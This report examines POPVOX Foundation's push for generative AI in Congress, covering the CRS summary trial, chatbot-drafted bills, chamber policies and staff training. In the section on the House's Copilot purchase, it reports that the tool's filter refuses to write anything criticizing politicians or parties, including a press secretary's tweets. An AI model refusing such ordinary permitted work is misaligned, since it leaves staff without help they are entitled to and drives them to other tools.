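# Marci Harris and POPVOX Foundation on the Use of AI Inside Congress

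## Marci Harris's argument for using AI in congressional offices

Marci Harris is a former congressional staffer who co-founded POPVOX Foundation, an American nonprofit that advises legislatures on technology. Since early 2023, she and her colleagues have argued that the House of Representatives and the Senate should let their staff use generative AI chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, provided a person checks the results. The foundation has published guides, trained staff and pressed both chambers to change their internal rules. Harris's colleagues wrote or presented much of this work, especially Aubrey Wilson, a former House committee staffer who joined the foundation in 2023.

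Marci Harris has a JD from the University of Memphis and an LLM from American University, according to the Harvard Ash Center's biography, *Marci Harris*. She began in local government, coordinating tornado recovery for Jackson, Tennessee, and then joined the staff of the House Ways and Means Committee, which handles tax law. She later co-founded POPVOX, Inc., a civic technology company, and POPVOX Foundation, a separate nonprofit launched in 2021. She is a policy fellow at the Ash Center for 2026–27. She was the foundation's executive director in early 2023. The Ash Center biography lists her as a co-founder of the foundation, and by spring 2026 Wilson was signing its newsletter as managing director.

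Harris and the foundation can only advise, because each chamber runs its own technology. In the House, the deputy to the Chief Administrative Officer (CAO) testified that the CAO is "the entity responsible for House technology deployment" (The Washington Times, 2024). The Committee on House Administration oversees the CAO and approves the chamber's AI policy. In the Senate, the Sergeant at Arms's technology staff decide which AI tools senators' offices may use.

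### The pacing problem

Harris bases her case on the "pacing problem," an idea from legal scholarship. In 2011 Gary Marchant, a professor at Arizona State University, and his co-editors published a book on the problem, in which legal and ethical oversight falls further behind fast-moving science and technology. Harris applied the term to Congress in a 2019 essay, three years before ChatGPT was released.

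In *Representative Bodies in the AI Era*, a report for legislatures, Harris and Wilson (2024) widen Marchant's definition to include Congress's slowness to use new technology as well as its slowness to regulate it. They blame outdated tools and missing skills for a gap between what legislatures can do and what constituents expect of them. They also think legislators who want to regulate AI need to become familiar with it first.

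By 2026 the foundation was putting this more strongly. Wilson (2026), in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, told House appropriators that Congress's rate of innovation is roughly flat while other sectors progress exponentially, leaving a deficit that Congress "will never overcome". Nobody has measured either rate, and the two curves that illustrate the idea in the 2024 report don't plot any data. The word "never" also seems at odds with a request for money to start closing the gap. The weaker claim that Congress adopts tools later than the people who lobby it and the agencies it oversees is easier to believe, and it is enough to support the argument.

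### What AI should do, and what it should not

Harris first argued for generative AI in February 2023, ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, with Daniel Schuman, then of the advocacy group Demand Progress, and Zach Graves, then head of the think tank Lincoln Network. *Bots in Congress* (Schuman, Harris and Graves 2023) starts with the amount of material that reaches a congressional office, such as mass emails from advocacy groups, constituents' tweets, letters and policy papers. It adopts the diagnosis of a Harvard paper, which found "a failure of absorptive capacity" in Congress. Absorptive capacity is an organization's ability to recognize the value of outside information, take it in and apply it.

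They attribute the failure mostly to a lack of resources. Congress began cutting its own budget in the mid-1990s, while messages kept increasing and more of the money went to security and buildings. The House has had 435 voting members since 1913, but the population has tripled, so each member represents far more people.

Schuman and colleagues think AI could give back some of the lost hours. It could write first drafts of press releases, speeches, letters and witness questions, and summarize government documents, hearing transcripts and bulk email. It could also search legislative data for likely co-sponsors or estimate a bill's chances of advancing. They compare the possible gain to what offices got from typewriters and computers, though AI, unlike those tools, needs disciplined human oversight. They do not expect it to fix Congress's wider dysfunction, and they warn that it may make some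 problems worse.

They listed casework letters, which an office writes to help a constituent deal with a federal agency, as routine drafting. But these letters are usually full of personal details, and House guidance now bars staff from putting constituent information into a chatbot, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). A chatbot can still supply the wording, but a person has to add the facts of the case.

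The article argued that AI should not be a source of policy expertise, because OpenAI itself warned that ChatGPT sometimes gave "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". It also argued that AI was unlikely to be much use for drafting legislation in the near term, since drafting takes specialized knowledge, attention to detail and judgment about context. It gave the example of "shall" and "may". An agency that "shall" issue a rule must do so, while one that "may" issue it can decline, so a chatbot that swaps the two words changes the legal meaning of a sentence that still reads well.

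As a remedy, Schuman and colleagues considered having Congress build its own drafting assistant from legislative records and improve it with human feedback. This might help an office that needs an amendment quickly and would otherwise wait for the Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose nonpartisan lawyers turn members' ideas into bill text. They advised against it for the time being because Congress and its few vendors had little skill at building such tools, the work would be expensive, and the error rate might never fall to an acceptable level.

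In the January 2024 report, Harris and Wilson expand this short list into a long program. They describe possible uses ranging from instant transcripts to financial disclosure forms, along with the risks of each. They want legislatures to begin with low-risk tasks, train staff and keep people responsible for the results. Drafting is no longer excluded. They suggest that after two to five years of experiment, some legislatures might have assistants that can draft legislation to fit a policy objective.

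### The consulting experiment

Harris and Wilson cited a 2023 experiment as evidence that staff would gain from AI. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran it with the Boston Consulting Group and found that consultants who used AI finished 12.2% more tasks on average, worked 25.1% faster and produced results of 40% higher quality than consultants without it.

These figures cover 18 tasks that the researchers had judged to be within the model's abilities. On another task, which they had judged to be beyond its abilities, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it. Harris and Wilson leave this result out of their account of the experiment. It matters for their argument because a staffer often can't tell beforehand which kind of task a new assignment is.

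The experiment also tested GPT-4, a model several generations old, so its gains and its failure are weak evidence about current tools. Harris and Wilson argue that consultants and legislative staff both analyze large amounts of information and make tailored recommendations. That comparison seems right for a background memo or a first draft of a speech, but much less so for work that one wrong word or citation can spoil, where a rise in average quality helps little. Staff also handle constituents' private data and write in the name of an elected official. The experiment supports the part of Harris's program that covers routine writing, but not much else in it.

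### Risks inside and outside the office

Harris and Wilson list hallucination (a chatbot presenting a false statement or invented source as fact) and bias among the risks of using AI to digest legislative material. Both were still concerns in 2026. Chatbots still occasionally invent bills, according to a Washington Post report that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried in August 2026. At a House hearing in June 2026, Representative Morgan Griffith raised the possibility that AI could give partisan answers.

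Leaks are a separate danger, because in 2023 the standard terms of most commercial chatbots let the company train its models on whatever a user typed. Both chambers told staff to keep non-public information out of chatbots, but Harris and Wilson called those instructions "unenforceable" and wrote that unapproved use was already happening. They wanted Congress to supply more private versions rather than ban the tools, since staff would go on using chatbots anyway.

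Other risks come from outside Congress and would exist even if no office used a chatbot. Schuman and colleagues imagined a campaign that fakes public support for a bill by sending unique, human-sounding messages from invented constituents. They also imagined a hostile state that clones the voices of a senator's major donors from online video and has a chatbot call the senator before a vote. In spring 2026, Wilson wrote in the foundation's newsletter, *Keeping Pace*, that members of both chambers had since experienced voice impersonation. She passed on the National Cybersecurity Alliance's advice to agree on a code word with a few trusted people and, if a call seems wrong, to hang up and call back on a stored number.

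The same newsletter warns about AI agents, programs that can carry out a whole assignment without a person approving each step. According to Wilson, no parliament had formally approved agents for internal use, but lobbyists and advocacy groups were already using them to follow legislation and contact offices. She gave no figures for how widespread this was.

Harris's position on how offices should answer machine-written mail is not entirely settled. The 2023 article is almost cheerful, suggesting that if AI writes both the letters and the replies, Congress may finally stop counting mail and go back to meeting people in person. The 2024 report is more worried, and warns against "an AI-talking-to-AI loop" that removes both constituent and lawmaker. Yet the same report recommends using generative AI to draft fast, personalized replies to constituents, and rates the complexity of doing so as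 low. A human reviewer is supposed to prevent such a loop. The weak point is that a busy office might not read each reply carefully, and neither publication offers evidence on whether it would.

### The Congressional Research Service test

Summarizing looked like one of the safer uses of AI in 2023. The best public test of it comes from the Congressional Research Service (CRS), Congress's nonpartisan research agency within the Library of Congress. CRS writes the bill summaries on Congress.gov and has a large backlog.

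In March 2024, Robert Newlen, then interim director of CRS, told a House panel that the service was developing five AI models to summarize bills, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Models to Help Summarize Bills Being Developed in Congress* (2024). He hoped to use them soon. On June 25, 2026, his successor, Karen Donfried, told the Committee on House Administration that CRS had tried six models on about 1,000 bills over two years, and that less than 3% of the output met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026). Legis1, a legislative news service, reported that the models wrote 3,000 summaries, which would mean that fewer than 90 met the standards.

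This is a bad result for anyone who hoped that AI could summarize bills unaided. How much it weakens Harris's argument depends on which uses were proposed and what CRS tested. Schuman and colleagues wanted AI to summarize incoming mail, transcripts and government documents. The 2024 report added legislation, on condition that staff verify the output. CRS was also testing whether AI could produce text that CRS could publish under its own name, which is a stricter standard than a staffer's private notes have to meet.

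Wilson had criticized that strictness three months before the hearing. Newlen, by then Acting Librarian of Congress, had told appropriators that CRS could not risk a single hallucination or bad citation. Wilson replied in her testimony that no AI system can meet a standard of "100 percent accuracy or nothing", and that an expensive platform held to it would sit unused. She has a point if most of the rejected summaries had one small flaw that an analyst could fix in a minute, but not if they misstated what the bills do. Neither FedScoop nor Legis1 gives the pass mark. They also don't report how long corrections took, so it is unclear whether the drafts saved any work.

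Neither account names the six models. By the end of a two-year test, the older ones would have been far behind the newest; Wilson's newsletter listed new flagship models from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek in April 2026 alone. The 3% figure is therefore a poor guide to how the best current model would handle the same bills.

CRS is still exploring the use of AI for bill summaries. In the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*, Donfried explains that staff have split the writing of a summary into steps, and that AI might begin by identifying which bills are headed for a vote so that analysts can work on those first. CRS already uses AI to write code for graphics and to analyze public comments on regulations. In fiscal 2027, it plans a 12-month comparison of ChatGPT, Claude, Google AI, Perplexity and Copilot.

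It also wants $1.6 million a year for five data scientists and AI developers and for more specialized, confidential models. The Library has separately asked for $5.4 million for an AI platform, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026). Donfried said that with that platform, CRS could train a model on legislative data and return to writing whole summaries. For now, she advises members' offices to ask CRS before trying a chatbot.

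Some offices already use AI. In *Chairman Steil Delivers Opening Remarks at Full Committee Hearing*, Bryan Steil, chairman of the Committee on House Administration, praises a tool built by Representative Keith Self's staff that summarizes introduced bills and suggests floor strategy for less than a dollar per analysis. The example shows that such summaries are cheap and that at least one office finds them useful, but Steil gives no accuracy figure.

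### Bill drafting since 2023

Later models have weakened part of the 2023 case against AI drafting, especially the objection that Congress lacks the skill and money to build its own tools. Self's staff built theirs in-house, and in January 2026 the Republican Study Committee, a group of House conservatives, used a tool it had developed to generate legislation meant to comply with the Byrd Rule. That Senate rule limits what Congress can put in a budget bill that passes by simple majority, and complying with it takes some of the most specialized drafting in Congress. Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026) describes the launch, when it was too early to tell whether the text would survive a challenge. Staff also use ordinary chatbots for drafting. One Republican aide told The Washington Post that he writes appropriations amendments with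 Copilot.

The argument that expert judgment is still needed has held up much better. Harris and Wilson had already reported in January 2024 that members and staff were sending the House's drafting lawyers a surge of chatbot-written bills. These drafts slowed the process the senders expected them to speed up, because the lawyers still had to review each one in full and now had more of them.

In August 2026 Politico interviewed eight current and former officials who had worked in or with the office, and the complaint had grown. One person who had advised the office said that fixing an AI draft takes longer than writing the bill from scratch, according to The Next Web's summary of the interviews, *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*. The officials described small but serious errors, such as citing the wrong section of existing law or defining "state" as the 50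 states, which cuts Washington, D.C. and tribal nations out of a program.

The request counts are less dramatic than the accounts given in interviews. Politico cited a 72% rise in requests to the office, but this covers only the first 60 days of the current Congress. Over the first 13 months, the office received 23,239 requests, up 5.7% from 21,979 in the same period of the previous Congress. Nobody has published a count of how many involved AI. If AI is overwhelming the lawyers, it is mainly because each draft takes more time, and the evidence for that is testimony from people who know the office. Warren Burke, who heads the office, partly supported their account when he told Congress in March 2026 that text from outside, whether written by a person or a computer, often takes significantly longer to review.

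Some of this trouble would remain even if the model never made a mistake. Wade Ballou, Burke's predecessor, gave Politico the example of a pot of money that could be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. A model may distinguish these correctly and still be unable to tell which one the member wants, and often the member has not decided. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) describes how Ward Hussey, the House's chief tax drafter for much of the postwar period, questioned committee staff about their choices and the alternatives before he wrote any text. A chatbot that turns an idea straight into a bill skips this questioning. The post suggests using AI during that conversation, over several rounds and alongside the experts, which seems more promising than waiting for models to improve.

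Harris and Schuman's position on drafting has changed little since 2023. Schuman told Politico that AI is good for many things but "not capable of drafting legislation that you would want to enact into law". Harris said of the office, "When we talk about Congress’s ability to legislate, we are talking about this office." In 2024, she and Wilson wrote that its lawyers would eventually need their own AI tools to keep up. By March 2026, a group of the office's staff was testing Copilot, mainly for legal research.

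## The House and Senate rules on AI, and the changes POPVOX Foundation sought

In April 2023, two months after Harris's first article on generative AI, POPVOX Foundation briefed Congress on how to adopt it. Harris and Wilson's 2024 report includes the briefing's timetable.

For the first three months, the foundation recommended letting staff experiment, clarifying the rules on new tools, sharing what offices learned and watching for fake advocacy campaigns. Between three and six months, it wanted hearings, expert studies, prototypes, and AI features in the software offices use for constituent mail. From six months to two years, it wanted Congress to spend more on its technology and form specialist teams for complex policy and oversight work. For years two to five, it proposed the largest changes to lawmaking, oversight and dealings with constituents.

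That same month, the House CAO set up a working group with 40 licenses for ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of the chatbot, so staff could try it and report back anonymously. Harris and Wilson's timeline dates the announcement to April 24, while the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, dates it to April 6. On June 26, the CAO told offices to use only ChatGPT Plus, and only for research and evaluation. The Committee on House Administration also borrowed a specialist from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, to work on AI policy. In September, the committee began publishing short updates it called "flash reports".

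Harris and Wilson don't claim to have caused these steps. They write that the House "independently took an approach that hewed closely to these suggestions", and the briefing mentions the House AI working group as a place to share information. Most of the early advice is also what any careful organization would do with a new tool, so the overlap is weak evidence of influence.

After the first few months, the House's actions matched the briefing's advice less closely. The Committee on House Administration held its hearing on AI in the legislative branch in January 2024, nine months after the briefing. It met the makers of constituent-management software in the summer of 2024. By then the advice to encourage these companies was out of date, because they had spent 2023 rushing to add AI features without prompting from Congress.

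### The flash reports

The Committee on House Administration published eight flash reports between September 2023 and December 2024, collected as *Artificial Intelligence Strategy & Implementation* (2023). It asked the CAO, the Clerk of the House, the Library of Congress and the Government Publishing Office to publicly list their uses of AI and to write policies that follow the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) risk framework. In 2024 it extended these requests to the Smithsonian, the Architect of the Capitol and the Capitol Police.

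The reports describe a ChatGPT trial that grew quickly. By December 2023 the CAO's group included more than 200 staffers from over 120 offices, and it eventually collected more than 200 uses. In February 2024 the CAO stopped paying for the licenses. Offices that wanted ChatGPT then had to buy it themselves, but they no longer had to report how they used it. The CAO hoped this would increase use.

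They also show that the committee, like the foundation, wanted the CAO to move faster and publish more. The committee asked for a House AI policy in August 2023 and received a preliminary draft the following March. It urged the CAO to publish a list of AI uses, but the CAO agreed only to keep one for House staff. It asked the CAO not to hold back training until the policy was ready, but the CAO held back most of it anyway. A lack of money may partly explain this, since the CAO's new AI Center of Excellence had no dedicated staff or funding and had to borrow people from other teams.

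### The five guardrails and the House AI policy

In March 2024 the committee held a private roundtable with House officers and outside experts, including people from NIST and the Defense Department. It then published five guardrails for AI in the House:

- People must make the final decisions, especially those with a significant impact.
- The House needs clear policies on privacy, data security and ethics, and accurate lists of the AI tools in use.
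- Technical staff should test tools for reliability and bias before the House adopts them, and keep checking them afterwards.
- The House should be open about how it uses AI and what data the tools process, and should consider disclosing when AI has helped to draft legislation.
- Members and staff need continuing training.

The committee kept these guardrails general so that each office could apply them in its own way, but they don't tell a staffer whether a particular task is allowed. The committee also followed its own advice on disclosure. FedScoop's *Congressional panel outlines five guardrails for AI use in House* reports that a footnote told readers an AI tool had helped with the editing.

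The committee approved the House AI policy, formally House Information Technology Policy 8 (HITPOL 8), in late August 2024 and announced it with the CAO on September 19. Under the policy, any House employee can propose a tool or a new use for one. The CAO's staff review the security risks and send a recommendation to the committee, which decides. According to Nextgov's *House of Representatives adopts baseline policy for AI use*, the CAO reviews tools for specific uses. A chatbot that is allowed for summarizing a public report may therefore not be allowed for casework. The committee also promised to review the whole policy at least once a year.

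Nextgov reported that the House could not release the full text because its cybersecurity recommendations were too sensitive. The New York Times' *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate* summarizes the foundation's review of the internal guidelines. House staff may generally use AI for internal work that involves no sensitive information or major decisions. They need a manager's approval for more sophisticated work, such as writing to constituents or drafting a member's talking points.

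Besides the ban on using constituents' personal information in casework, the review found that staff may not generate deepfakes. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that current House guidance also prohibits using AI to make personnel decisions or finalize legislation, so a chatbot can help write a bill, but a person has to finish it.

The committee describes the deepfake ban more narrowly, as covering the generation of deepfake images and their use without the owner's permission. A ban on all synthetic likenesses might have covered a disabled member's use of an AI voice. In July 2024 Representative Jennifer Wexton, whose illness had affected her speech, began using an AI model of her own earlier voice, including on the House floor. The committee says the policy instead let it speed up approval of AI that supplements assistive technology.

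The rules had been much tighter in 2023. *Unleashing Efficiency*, a handout from that December by the Foundation for American Innovation and POPVOX Foundation, quotes internal House guidance that barred offices from sharing even draft speeches, press releases or bills with AI tools. The guidance ruled out much of the drafting that Harris had recommended that February.

### The Senate's rules and the approved tools

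The Senate started later than the House but allowed more tools. In December 2023 the Sergeant at Arms's chief information officer authorized ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Microsoft's chatbot, while the House allowed only ChatGPT Plus. Senate staff could use the three for research and evaluation, and only with non-sensitive data.

In October 2025 the Senate adopted a two-tier framework for AI tools. The Senate has not published it, but Wilson described it to FedScoop. Tier 1 tools can handle non-sensitive Senate data, and Tier 2 tools can handle official Senate data. The first Tier 2 approvals, for Copilot, Gemini (the successor to Bard) and ChatGPT, came in March 2026, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*.

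The Senate memo approving these tools is public because 404 Media obtained it and printed the full text in *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use*. Every Senate employee can use Copilot Chat for free and can also have one free license for either Gemini or ChatGPT Enterprise. Copilot Chat has access only to what a user puts in a prompt and does not search email, shared folders or Teams chats by itself. This lowers the risk of an accidental leak, but staffers have to supply any file they want help with.

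Approval for Senate data does not cover everything an office holds. Senate policy still advises staff not to enter personally identifiable information or details of physical security, according to the foundation's review. Caseworkers therefore probably gain the least from the change. The New York Times found it unclear what the approvals mean for committee aides who work with classified material.

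In April 2026, Roll Call's *Congress has been slow on AI. This staffer tried his own thing* listed four chatbots that the CAO had conditionally approved, based on the foundation's review. The Philadelphia Inquirer named the same four in August and reported that more tools were under review.

| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Approved chatbots | Copilot, Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude | Copilot, Gemini, ChatGPT |
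| Who decides | The CAO reviews and the Committee on House Administration approves | The Sergeant at Arms's chief information officer |
| Main limit on data | No sensitive material, including constituents' information | Official Senate data allowed, but staff should leave out personal and physical security details |
| Who pays | The House for 6,000 Copilot licenses; offices for their own ChatGPT subscriptions | The Sergeant at Arms |

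The obvious difference between the tools approved in the House and Senate is Claude. In *Can Congress Use AI*, an interview with the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Wilson says the mismatch leaves staff confused about what each chamber has approved. Two aides working on the same bill in different chambers may not have the same tools.

### The House's Copilot purchase

In March 2024 the CAO announced that it would remove the commercial version of Copilot from House computers until a government version was available. In the summer of 2025, the House bought 6,000 Copilot licenses. The House already ran on Microsoft software, and officials thought Copilot would be a more secure way to keep congressional work inside a single system. Offices could sign up from January 2026, in theory only if they had their own written AI policy.

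By August 2026 about half of the licenses were in use, and the House had extended the deal. That is a fair start for a tool that offices had to request, though roughly 3,000 licenses were idle. Some offices may prefer ChatGPT. The *expenditure trend scan* by POPVOX, the company Harris co-founded, found about $71,000 of identifiable spending on AI tools in House records for the first quarter of 2026, 3.5 times as much as a year earlier. Most of it went to ChatGPT, in the same months that Copilot became available. The records can't show how use of the two compares, because no entry names Copilot.

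Copilot also has a filter that blocks political requests. The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes a refusal to write anything that "criticizes or condemns political parties, politicians, or political groups", including tweets. The filter makes sense for the Clerk's office or the CAO, which serve both parties, but it is a poor fit for a member's press secretary, whose job may involve criticizing the other party several times a day.

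The filter may also undermine officials' reason for buying Copilot, which was to keep drafts in a single system. A press secretary who gets a refusal can take the draft to ChatGPT or Claude instead. Nobody has published figures on how often this happens.

### The foundation's requests

In January 2025 the House passed its rules for the new Congress, which directed the committee and House officers to keep integrating AI in line with HITPOL 8. In *Next Steps on New AI Rules*, Harris welcomed this and asked the House to revise HITPOL 8 to "encourage responsible innovation and prioritize Members’ representational duties", meaning the work members do on behalf of their constituents.

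Harris did not propose any wording, so it is hard to say what the revised policy would allow, but the restrictions on constituent mail suggest what she may have had in mind. A letter to a constituent is a security risk because it contains personal data. Writing such letters is also a central part of a member's job, and a policy that started from members' duties might put more effort into finding a safe way to write them with AI. The Copilot filter, which arrived a year later, raises the same problem for political speech.

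She also asked for an AI working group of technical, policy and oversight experts, with an outside advisory panel, to coordinate the House's efforts. It would have been separate from the 2023 group, which was set up to try out ChatGPT and had finished by the autumn of 2024. Her other requests were for more staff training and for money for AI projects at CRS, GAO, the Congressional Budget Office and the House's own digital team.

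By the end of 2025, the foundation was focusing on secrecy in how Congress approves tools. In *The Future of Constituent Engagement*, Wilson (2025) told a House subcommittee that the processes for getting a tool approved by the House or selling it to the House were "a black box" and that reviews took too long. She asked the CAO to publish its technology, cybersecurity and purchasing requirements. After the Senate's announcement in March 2026, she told FedScoop that neither chamber had a public list of approved tools or approval requirements. She said this made it difficult to hold the chambers accountable or compare them with executive agencies.

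Staff can read the official guidance on internal websites, and the foundation's newsletter, Keeping Pace, directs them there or to the foundation's own tracker. The public has only the tracker and whatever reporters obtain, so national newspapers have relied on a small nonprofit to explain Congress's rules. This supports Wilson's complaint, but it also means outsiders can't check the foundation's summary against the full policies.

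Wilson also criticized the technology offices for approving tools without providing much training. She told AEI that the technology offices don't want to dictate how members' offices use AI, because they think each member should set the comfort level for their own staff. That is reasonable when every member runs a separate office, but basic lessons on using the tools safely would leave members just as free to decide.

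### The administrators' case for caution

The administrators present themselves as open to AI. Clocker (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, his testimony as deputy CAO, included generative AI in the office's "constant endeavor to achieve greater efficiency through innovation." He also said that adversaries will use the same tools. That is a good reason to check a product carefully before giving it access to House data, and also a reason to get staff used to AI soon, since they will have to recognize how attackers use it.

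Joseph Morelle, the committee's senior Democrat, told the 2024 roundtable that AI was "a tremendous opportunity" for the House but also brought "bias, inaccuracy, vulnerability of sensitive data". When the House announced its policy that September, he said work on the legal and ethical questions was continuing and the policy was a foundation on which to "begin safe use". Catherine Szpindor, then the CAO, said the policy would help members and staff protect sensitive information while letting them use AI to serve the public better, according to the Committee on House Administration's *CHA, CAO Announce House of Representatives AI Policy* (2024).

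These are strong arguments for reviewing tools and limiting what staff can type into them. A congressional office holds immigration files, medical details and security plans, and it can't take them back once they leak.

They are much weaker arguments for keeping the basic rules secret. The Senate memo that 404 Media published contains product names, license terms and general assurances about security, and nothing that would obviously help an attacker. The Clerk, the Library of Congress and the Government Publishing Office already publish lists of their AI uses. The House may have good reasons to withhold the technical parts of HITPOL 8, but in 2024 the CAO gave staff a plain-language explanation of the policy and a list of the uses it had vetted. Publishing those two documents, with any sensitive details removed, would meet much of Wilson's request.

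## The foundation's guidance for staff, and how staff use AI in practice

Both chambers encourage offices to write their own AI policies. In 2025 POPVOX Foundation published *Generative AI Use Policy*, a short template that any office can fill in and adopt. The policy adds to the chamber's rules, and each staffer signs a statement agreeing to follow it.

### The template policy

The template reserves four kinds of decisions for people: policy positions and votes, the outcome of constituents' cases, hiring and other personnel matters, and the final edit of anything the public will see. It bars "replacing human judgment" in these decisions, so a staffer could still ask a chatbot for the arguments on both sides of a vote.

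The much longer list of data that staff may not enter includes contact details, Social Security numbers, financial and health information, immigration status, and the details of constituents' cases. It also includes classified material, confidential committee papers, unpublished draft legislation, internal strategy, security and office procedures, personnel records and private email.

That rules out a good deal of ordinary congressional work, such as a legislative aide pasting in an unfiled amendment to check its grammar. The template also applies the same rules to all approved tools, so a Senate office that adopted the 2025 text unchanged would forbid some things the Senate now allows. But the foundation tells offices to adapt the text and check the latest official guidance.

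A third set of bans covers deception: deepfakes, misleading social media posts, false statements attributed to the member, and invented quotes, statistics or sources. Press secretaries routinely write quotes for their bosses to approve. Presumably a chatbot may draft these quotes too if the member approves them, but the template doesn't address this.

Before staff use a chatbot, the foundation advises them to confirm that the chamber has approved it and consider how sensitive the material is. While using it, they should replace real cases with general examples and leave out anything they are unsure about. Afterwards, they should check every fact and rewrite the text in the office's voice.

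Each person is responsible for what they produce, use or sign off on. Staff must report suspected misuse, but the template names nobody to report it to and sets no penalty. Training is "strongly encouraged" rather than required.

The foundation recommends modest uses of AI, including background research, summaries of public reports, first drafts of newsletters, meeting agendas, and standard replies that contain no personal information.

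### An illustration: a delayed immigration case

In a hypothetical case, a constituent writes to her representative that her green card application has been pending for 16 months and that she may lose her job. Under the template, the caseworker could give an approved chatbot this request: "Draft a standard letter from a congressional office to someone whose immigration application is taking longer than expected. Say that the office will ask the agency for an update and cannot promise a result. Leave blanks for the name, dates and next steps." The caseworker could also ask for a plain-language guide to the application process, based on the agency's public web pages.

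The caseworker must not give the chatbot the constituent's letter, name, contact details, case number or immigration status. Deleting her name from the letter would not be enough, because the template also bars case details. So the chatbot can't summarize her file or suggest why her application is stuck.

The caseworker then checks the draft against the agency's current information, fills in the blanks outside the chatbot and rewrites anything that doesn't sound like the office. A person also decides how hard to press the agency and when the case is finished. The caseworker is responsible for the draft, and whoever signs the letter is responsible for signing it. The template does not require a second reader, so an office that wants a supervisor to read every reply has to add that rule.

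A chatbot saves little time on this case. Once the office has a good standard letter, it can reuse that letter without AI, and most of the remaining work involves facts that the caseworker can't enter into a chatbot.

### The casework guide and the research primer

In an earlier foundation guide, *AI Tools for Casework*, Anne Meeker (2024) let caseworkers do more with AI but told them to check their chamber's rules, leave out identifying information and verify the results.

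One sample prompt asks ChatGPT to summarize notes from a call with the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an office within the IRS that helps taxpayers. The notes refer to the constituent as "C" but mention suspected identity theft, a planned surgery and calls from bill collectors. The 2025 template would bar these notes as case details and health information. Its stricter rule seems right, since a few unusual facts can identify a person without a name. But it also rules out one of the most useful tasks in the guide, because caseworkers turn hurried notes into clear summaries all day.

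The guide is unusually frank about mistakes, and prints corrections beside the chatbot's answers. ChatGPT used an outdated name for a veterans' program and the wrong title for its application form. In a form letter, it promised to handle information "in compliance with privacy laws", most of which don't apply to Congress. Another prompt asked Claude for a memo on a Senate Aging Committee hearing, and the memo came back labeled as a House Ways and Means Committee hearing. (Neither chamber had approved Claude then, as the guide acknowledges.)

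Meeker hoped that AI would help new caseworkers catch up with experienced ones, but experienced caseworkers are more likely to notice that a program has changed its name. New caseworkers would have to look up every detail, which is good training but takes up some of the time AI saves.

The foundation's 2025 primer, *Understanding AI-Powered Deep Research Tools*, covers tools that search many sources over 10 to 20 minutes and write a report with citations. The primer suggests using an ordinary prompt to find the Education Department's budget for Title I, a program of federal aid to schools. It suggests deep research for a study of Title I's funding and results over five years that draws on GAO reports, state audits and academic research.

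The foundation tells staff to enter only public information, check claims against official sources, and remember that the AI company may log their queries. Logging matters for oversight work because a query alone can reveal what a committee is investigating.

Some of the primer's other advice is less careful. It credits deep research with "comprehensive source verification", then tells staff to verify the results themselves. It also recommends ordinary prompts for quick fact-checking, even though it describes them as relying on what the model already knows. A staffer who checks a chatbot's answer this way may get the same mistake again.

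### Training

Wilson runs much of the foundation's training one office at a time. She told AEI that staff at large briefings are often uncomfortable asking what they really want to know. A chief of staff invites her to meet with the whole Washington team, and sometimes the district team too. She begins with the chamber's rules and the office's own policy. If the office has no policy, the chief of staff can use the session to discuss one. Then she explains how chatbots work and enters prompts into the approved models live, so staff can compare the answers.

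Many staffers had never written a prompt. Early on, one of their most common requests was help with acronyms for bill titles. Wilson prefers to show them how to explain a complicated policy in language constituents would understand. District offices also use AI to translate information about federal services.

The foundation also ran an "AI Summer Camp" in 2025. It doesn't appear to have published attendance figures or results for the camp or the office visits. The best available estimate is from the Washington Examiner, which reported in April 2025 that Wilson had helped train "dozens of offices". That is a lot for a small nonprofit, but Congress has more than 500 members' offices, plus committees.

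The training has not cleared up the confusion across Congress. In March 2026 Wilson testified that staff in every session she had given said they felt behind and "unsure of what is permitted". She was asking for money for permanent training, so she had a reason to stress the need, and people who attend training are likely to be those with questions. Still, reporters heard much the same from staff that summer.

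### Labels on AI-written communications

In their January 2024 report, Harris and Wilson suggested that the House update its Communications Standards Manual, which covers members' official communications. They proposed requiring disclosure for certain types of AI-generated content, though they did not say which, with an official symbol to show that AI was involved. They also suggested digital tools to verify that messages are authentic, and a way for constituents to raise concerns about AI-generated communications.

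The 2025 template does not require staff to disclose AI use. An office could follow it fully without telling a constituent that a chatbot drafted the letter they received, and a staffer would not have to tell a supervisor either.

The report and the template differ partly because the report addressed the whole House, while the template is for a single office, which can't create an official House symbol. But an office could easily add a line to its newsletter, and the template doesn't include one even as an option.

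There is a reasonable case for not labeling AI-assisted text. Staff have always written in their bosses' names, and if everything AI touched carried a label, labels would soon be so common that readers would ignore them. Labels make more sense for synthetic images and voices, which people may mistake for real recordings, and for replies to personal letters, because constituents assume that someone has read what they wrote. Harris and Wilson's idea of labeling only some content could handle this, but someone would have to list which content needs a label.

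### What staff do with the rules

Harris and Wilson called the chambers' early data rules "unenforceable" and asked for secure tools, pointing to GAO, which had deployed an internal language model called Project Galileo in September 2023. By the summer of 2026, both chambers were supplying staff with chatbots on more secure terms, so there was some evidence on whether providing such tools had worked.

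The Washington Post interviewed more than two dozen lawmakers and staffers for the August 2026 investigation that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried. Most of the staffers said they didn't know the rules. A former senior Republican House aide, whose office subscribed to ChatGPT and Claude, said, "We just had a free-for-all."

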